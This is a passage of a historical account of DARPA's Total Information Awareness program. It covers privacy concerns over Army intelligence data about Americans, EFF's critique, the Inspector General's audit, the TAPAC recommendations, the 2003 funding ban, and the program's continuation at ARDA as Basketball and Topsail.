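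Although DARPA also allowed real intelligence in component tests, Popp told Technology Review that all the research on transactions used synthetic data. Researchers may have had permission to use real intelligence but not yet used it. Intelligence that agencies already held could have made the simulation more realistic, but the hypothesis concerned records they did not hold, so testing it fully would have required access to those records. Popp said that if the research showed a significant benefit, Congress, policymakers and the public would decide whether to allow that access.

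## Information about Americans, the audit and the end of DARPA's network

DARPA assured Congress that TIA's research and tests used only data that was either wholly synthetic or foreign intelligence and counterintelligence that the government had legally obtained and could legally use. The synthetic data posed no risk to real people's privacy apart from a chance resemblance. The assurance about real intelligence covered only its legality, and intelligence agencies may lawfully hold some information about Americans, so the data could have fit DARPA's description and still included such information.

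### Americans in the Army's databases

The best evidence that the network's data included information about Americans is the INSCOM information paper of January 15, 2003. INSCOM wrote that the IOC took in hundreds of millions of events a day, and that in such a system "inadvertent collection of U.S. person information does occur". It did not estimate how often. If one event in a million contained such information, 100 million events a day would bring in 100 such items daily.

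INSCOM could also collect some information about Americans on purpose. A Defense Department intelligence unit could collect information identifying a US person if it needed the information for an assigned function and the information fell into one of thirteen permitted categories. INSCOM's functions were foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, including work on international terrorism, so an American suspected of helping a foreign terrorist group could be a legitimate subject.

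Four sets of rules applied to the center that held the main node.

| Rule | Whom or what it covered | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 12333 (1981) | All US intelligence agencies | Gave them their authority to collect intelligence |
| Defense Department Regulation 5240.1-R | The department's intelligence units | Applied the order and listed the thirteen categories |
| Army Regulation 381-10 | Army intelligence | Applied the order within the Army |
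| United States Signals Intelligence Directive 18 (USSID 18) | Intercepted communications and other signals | Restricted the collection of information about US persons |

Suppose INSCOM's databases received an intercepted call between a suspect in Pakistan and a shopkeeper in Ohio. Filters built into the databases under USSID 18 might remove the shopkeeper's details. If they didn't, the details would stay unnoticed in the database until an analyst searched for the suspect. If the shopkeeper had nothing to do with INSCOM's mission, staff had to delete the information or pass it to an appropriate agency. Any mention of the shopkeeper in an intelligence report had to go through a legal and oversight review before publication. The reviewers could keep the name, replace it with a general description or remove it.

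The review protected people from appearing in finished reports, but it came too late to keep their information out of an experiment, because a tool could process the call without anyone publishing a report about it. The main protections earlier were the filters and the deletion rule, and INSCOM acknowledged that the filters let some information through.

INSCOM argued that DARPA's tools did not give analysts access to anything the Army did not already hold lawfully, and only helped them search many databases faster. But DARPA itself wrote that the difficulty of putting scattered personal data together, its "practical obscurity", protects privacy, and that TIA's search tools could remove this protection. DARPA ranked searches of databases about foreigners as the least concerning use of the tools, followed by searches for foreigners in databases that also contained Americans, and then searches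 for Americans. Going by INSCOM's description, its databases belonged in the middle group.

Two of Poindexter's draft directives also suggest that the program's staff expected to find Americans in the real data. Directive 2 is titled "Data Containing Information About U.S. Persons". In Directive 3, Poindexter wrote that synthetic data avoided using data that "might contain" such information.

### Training and borrowed data

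Program Directive 1 required everyone who supported a test node, including contractors, to take annual training in intelligence oversight, the rules meant to keep intelligence work within the law. Each node was to provide the training. Current staff had 30 days to complete it, and new staff had 30 days from joining. Poindexter wanted staff to understand how sensitive the data was.

Program Directive 5 covered resources that other agencies lent or gave to the program. Poindexter recognized that these might contain data the program was not allowed to have. He barred staff from acquiring or using any resource "known to contain" prohibited data and told them to report violations immediately. The directive did not require anyone to inspect a resource before accepting it, so staff could unknowingly accept prohibited data without breaking the rule.

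Like the other directives, both are drafts from April 7, 2003, months after the tests began. Army and Defense Department rules already applied to the host agencies during the earlier tests. But the directives are not evidence that contractors had received the training before that date, or that DARPA had a program-wide policy on borrowed data.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objections

Within weeks of DARPA's report, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, responded with its *Review of May 20 Report on Total Information Awareness*. EFF concluded that DARPA was testing TIA on real data about US persons, apparently from Defense Department intelligence files. EFF based this on the assurance about lawfully obtained information and on Poindexter's statement that staff analyzed "real data".

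Neither passage establishes that the data concerned Americans. INSCOM's paper is better evidence, but it supports the narrower claim that the Army's databases contained some information about Americans and that the Army wanted to search those databases with DARPA's tools. It does not show how many Americans appeared in the data for any particular test. The data from detainees in Afghanistan, for example, may have included very few.

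EFF's other objections were mostly about what would happen if agencies adopted the tools. DARPA had stressed that it was not building a central database. EFF replied that this was little comfort, since Genisys was meant to have much the same effect. DARPA answered that leaving the data where it was and extracting only what matched a specific query reduced the opportunities for misuse. That is a real advantage over copying everything into a government computer, but an analyst could still put together a detailed picture of one person's life.

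DARPA and EFF also disagreed about errors. DARPA wrote that TIA raised no particular concerns about accuracy, because it would search data held by others, and any mistakes in that data would be there however the government searched it. EFF asked how people would clear their names if an analyst wrongly suspected them, or whether they would even know. DARPA called for audits of the system and punishment for staff who misused it, but those measures would not help someone who came under suspicion because an authorized analyst relied on a bad record.

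DARPA put much of its hope in technical safeguards. Researchers at PARC, a research center in Palo Alto, were working on a "privacy appliance", an independently controlled device that would sit between the analyst and a private database. It would release identifying details only to authorized users and keep an unalterable record of searches. It would also block combinations of queries that could identify someone, even if each query was harmless on its own. For instance, an analyst might be allowed to ask how many people on a flight had paid cash, but not to keep narrowing the question until only one passenger was left.

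EFF complained that DARPA had not discussed how well such methods would work in a large system. The National Research Council later pointed out that information that is safe to release from each of two databases may identify people when combined. The PARC researchers had recognized this problem and planned a further appliance for the combined data, but it was still a research project.

Senator Wyden, whose provision had forced DARPA to write the report, was not satisfied by it either. *Wyden Questions Pentagon's TIA Report* (Mark, 2003) quoted him in late June as still "deeply concerned."

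### The Inspector General's audit

Senators Charles Grassley, Chuck Hagel and Bill Nelson had meanwhile asked the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General to look into the program. Its auditors worked from January to October 2003 and published their report on December 12. They mainly examined whether DARPA had put controls into its development contracts to keep the technology properly managed once other agencies were using it.

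The auditors' chief criticism was that DARPA had not carried out a privacy impact assessment, in which an agency explains how it will build privacy protections into a new system. The E-Government Act of 2002 required these assessments for many federal systems, but the requirement did not apply to intelligence systems, and the White House budget office had not yet issued its guidance. The auditors accepted that DARPA had no legal duty to do an assessment, but thought it should have done one anyway because the Defense Department expected police and other law enforcement agencies to use the technology, and adding protections later could be expensive.

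The auditors also examined three contracts and one other agreement for TIA's architecture. None of the contracts required the contractor to deliver any work on privacy, but the other agreement included a subcontract for privacy protection. DARPA had left the standard privacy clauses out of the contracts, reasoning that the program used only legally obtained or synthetic data.

DARPA's director replied that the auditors should have made it clearer that no assessment was required, and denied that DARPA was building a system for domestic law enforcement. A law enforcement agency that wanted the tools would need approval from Congress and would have to do its own assessment. The auditors answered that a senior official had told the press that TIA, if it proved useful, would go to the intelligence, counterintelligence and law enforcement communities. These positions are compatible, since DARPA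 could develop a tool for intelligence analysts while its superiors planned to pass it on to the police. The two sides disagreed about when someone had to consider how the police would use it. The auditors had the better case, because early design decisions would limit what later users could fix.

The official responsible for defense research wanted the auditors to conclude that TIA had not violated US privacy policies. The auditors responded that their report "does not assert or conclude that any privacy violations have occurred", but they did not conclude that none had.

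The audit is good evidence about DARPA's planning and contracts, but it cannot settle whether the tests exposed information about Americans. The auditors visited DARPA's headquarters, interviewed staff there and officials from other Defense Department offices, including those for privacy, intelligence oversight and legal matters, and read laws, contracts and statements of work. They listed no visit to INSCOM and no inspection of the data on the network, and they attributed to DARPA the statement that participating agencies had obtained their data lawfully. They also reported DARPA's position that using intelligence and synthetic data did not affect the privacy interests of US persons. For the intelligence data, that position is hard to reconcile with INSCOM's paper.

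The auditors recommended that the Defense Department conduct a privacy impact assessment before continuing similar research and appoint an official to oversee privacy in that research. The department agreed to both, though it considered its two new oversight boards equivalent to an assessment during the research phase. By then Congress had cut off most of the program's money.

### The Pentagon's advisory committee

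One of the two boards was the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee (TAPAC), eight outside experts whom Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld appointed in February 2003. Newton Minow, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, led it. TAPAC's 2004 report, *Safeguarding Privacy in the Fight Against Terrorism*, called TIA "a flawed effort to achieve worthwhile ends". It faulted DARPA for appearing insensitive to privacy and for describing the program unclearly and inconsistently.

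The committee considered data mining a vital tool against terrorism, but warned that searching the personal data of Americans who had done nothing suspicious could become a modern version of the general searches that the Bill of Rights was meant to prevent. It also found that TIA was far from unique. John Marsh, a committee member and former Secretary of the Army, later cited a government survey at a hearing in August 2004, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Privacy and Civil Liberties in the Hands of the Government Post-September 11* (2005). The survey had found 122 data mining efforts involving personal information, of which 88 were already running and 34 were planned.

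TAPAC made twelve recommendations, seven for the Defense Department and five for the government as a whole. Before an agency mined data about Americans, its head would have to approve the work in writing, after considering whether a less intrusive method would work and whether the false positive rate was acceptable. The agency would use as little data as possible and remove names where it could. If it needed data that identified US persons, it would have to apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which secretly reviews requests for intelligence surveillance.

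Marsh called the proposals for outside oversight, including the court's role, the committee's strongest and most controversial. The Computing Research Association (CRA, 2004) noted that Heather Mac Donald of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, had objected to the court requirement in the Washington Post. According to ASIS International's *Digging Deeper into Data Mining* (2004), committee members William Coleman and Floyd Abrams wrote separate statements disagreeing about how to weigh privacy against security.

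To address the worry that judges would slow down urgent work, Marsh testified that the court could approve a whole program at once, and that in an emergency an agency could search first and seek approval afterward. This would resolve much of the concern, but a judge approving a whole program would have less opportunity to consider the individual people in the data.

Rumsfeld called the committee's work a "useful contribution to the national dialogue". But in *Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee Statement Received* (2004), the Department of Defense did not commit to adopting the recommendations and noted that some of the issues were outside its responsibility.

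### Congress closes the office

Congress had barred spending on TIA while TAPAC was still working. The ban, Section 8131 of the defense spending law for fiscal year 2004 (Public Law 108-87), took effect on September 30, 2003. According to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, Congress directed DARPA to close the IAO but let four research projects for foreign intelligence continue. Three of the four had originally been part of TIA.

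The text of Section 8131, which the National Research Council reprinted, also exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence". A classified annex described these tools, and the foreign intelligence budget was to fund them. Agencies could deploy them only in lawful military operations outside the United States, or in foreign intelligence work wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. The last condition was looser than the February law's, which referred to US persons and so also protected permanent residents. The ordinary intelligence rules still covered permanent residents.

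Congress defined TIA broadly, so the ban covered any successor program and any component that DARPA had developed, in any part of the federal government. A project that was renamed or moved would have been legal only if it fell within the exemption, which was described in an annex the public could not read.

The closure ended work that many of the program's critics wanted. PARC lost its funding for the privacy appliance. Marsh told Congress it was regrettable that the ban had stopped DARPA's privacy research along with its data mining research. The Computing Research Association had opposed deploying TIA until someone solved its privacy problems, but had wanted the research to continue. Peter Harsha, the association's director of government affairs, argued in *Total Information Awareness* (2006) that supporters of a ban had "succeeded in driving the research underground", where outsiders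 could not examine its methods or safeguards.

Harsha also reported the opposing argument of Jim Harper, who ran the privacy website Privacilla. Harper had said that groups like his tried to stop government programs while they were small because large ones were too hard to stop. A funding ban could do that only if it also covered the secret budget, which Congress had exempted.

The National Research Council's committee agreed with Harsha that the ban had moved the work out of public view, and added that this had freed it from earlier legal restrictions. The second claim seems too strong, since Section 8131 still limited where agencies could deploy the exempted tools. But because the work was classified, the public could not check whether agencies kept to those limits.

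### Basketball and Topsail

The fullest public account of what happened next is Shane Harris's 2006 National Journal article, *TIA Lives On*. Using documents and unnamed intelligence sources, Harris found that two of TIA's most important parts had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research body at NSA headquarters in Maryland that served the intelligence agencies.

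The first was the prototype system, the architecture that tied TIA's tools together. In late 2002, Hicks and Associates, which had helped design the network, won a $19 million contract to build the system. After Congress cut off the money, Brian Sharkey, an executive at the firm, told subcontractors by email that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that the project would now be called Basketball. Harris's sources identified the sponsor as ARDA. Another employee reminded colleagues to refer to TIA as terminated.

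Public records support this part of the story. A Defense Department document from fiscal year 2004 called Basketball a "closed-loop, end-to-end prototype system" for early warning and decision support. The Inspector General's auditors had listed a TIA contract with the same phrase in its title. The document also showed that Basketball had funding until at least September 2004 and was being tested at a research center run jointly by ARDA and SAIC, the company that owned Hicks and Associates.

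The second part was Genoa II, the successor to the Genoa software that analysts had used on the network. ARDA renamed it Topsail. SAIC won a $3.7 million Topsail contract in October 2005, and the government's announcement described Topsail's purpose in nearly the same words that earlier documents had used for Genoa II. By February 2006, an Air Force laboratory that managed the contracts had said Topsail was being canceled for lack of funds. Harris could not find out whether Basketball was still running.

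The National Research Council also wrote that much of the research had moved, but it cited Harris's article, so its statement is not independent confirmation. Harsha had reported in April 2004 that ARDA had taken over much of the work, but could not find out how much.

It is less clear what happened to the network's nodes. Harris traced the prototype software and its contracts to ARDA, but did not report that the connections between INSCOM and the other agencies moved with them. The tests at the ARDA and SAIC center suggest that development had a new site. Some of the older software may have stayed in use at INSCOM, where engineers had permanently installed two Genoa tools in 2002 and DARPA had planned to leave working prototypes.

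Harris's article came out during a controversy over the NSA's eavesdropping on the calls and emails of people in the United States, which raised the question of whether the agency was using TIA's tools to do it. The documents Harris obtained did not show that it was. Robert Popp, formerly Poindexter's deputy, said the NSA had not used the tools for domestic eavesdropping as part of his research, but he could not say what it might have done separately. The NSA would not confirm or deny anything.

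Earlier that month, Wyden had asked at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing whether Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. John Negroponte, the Director of National Intelligence, and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, said they did not know. General Michael Hayden, Negroponte's deputy and a former director of the NSA, asked to answer in closed session.
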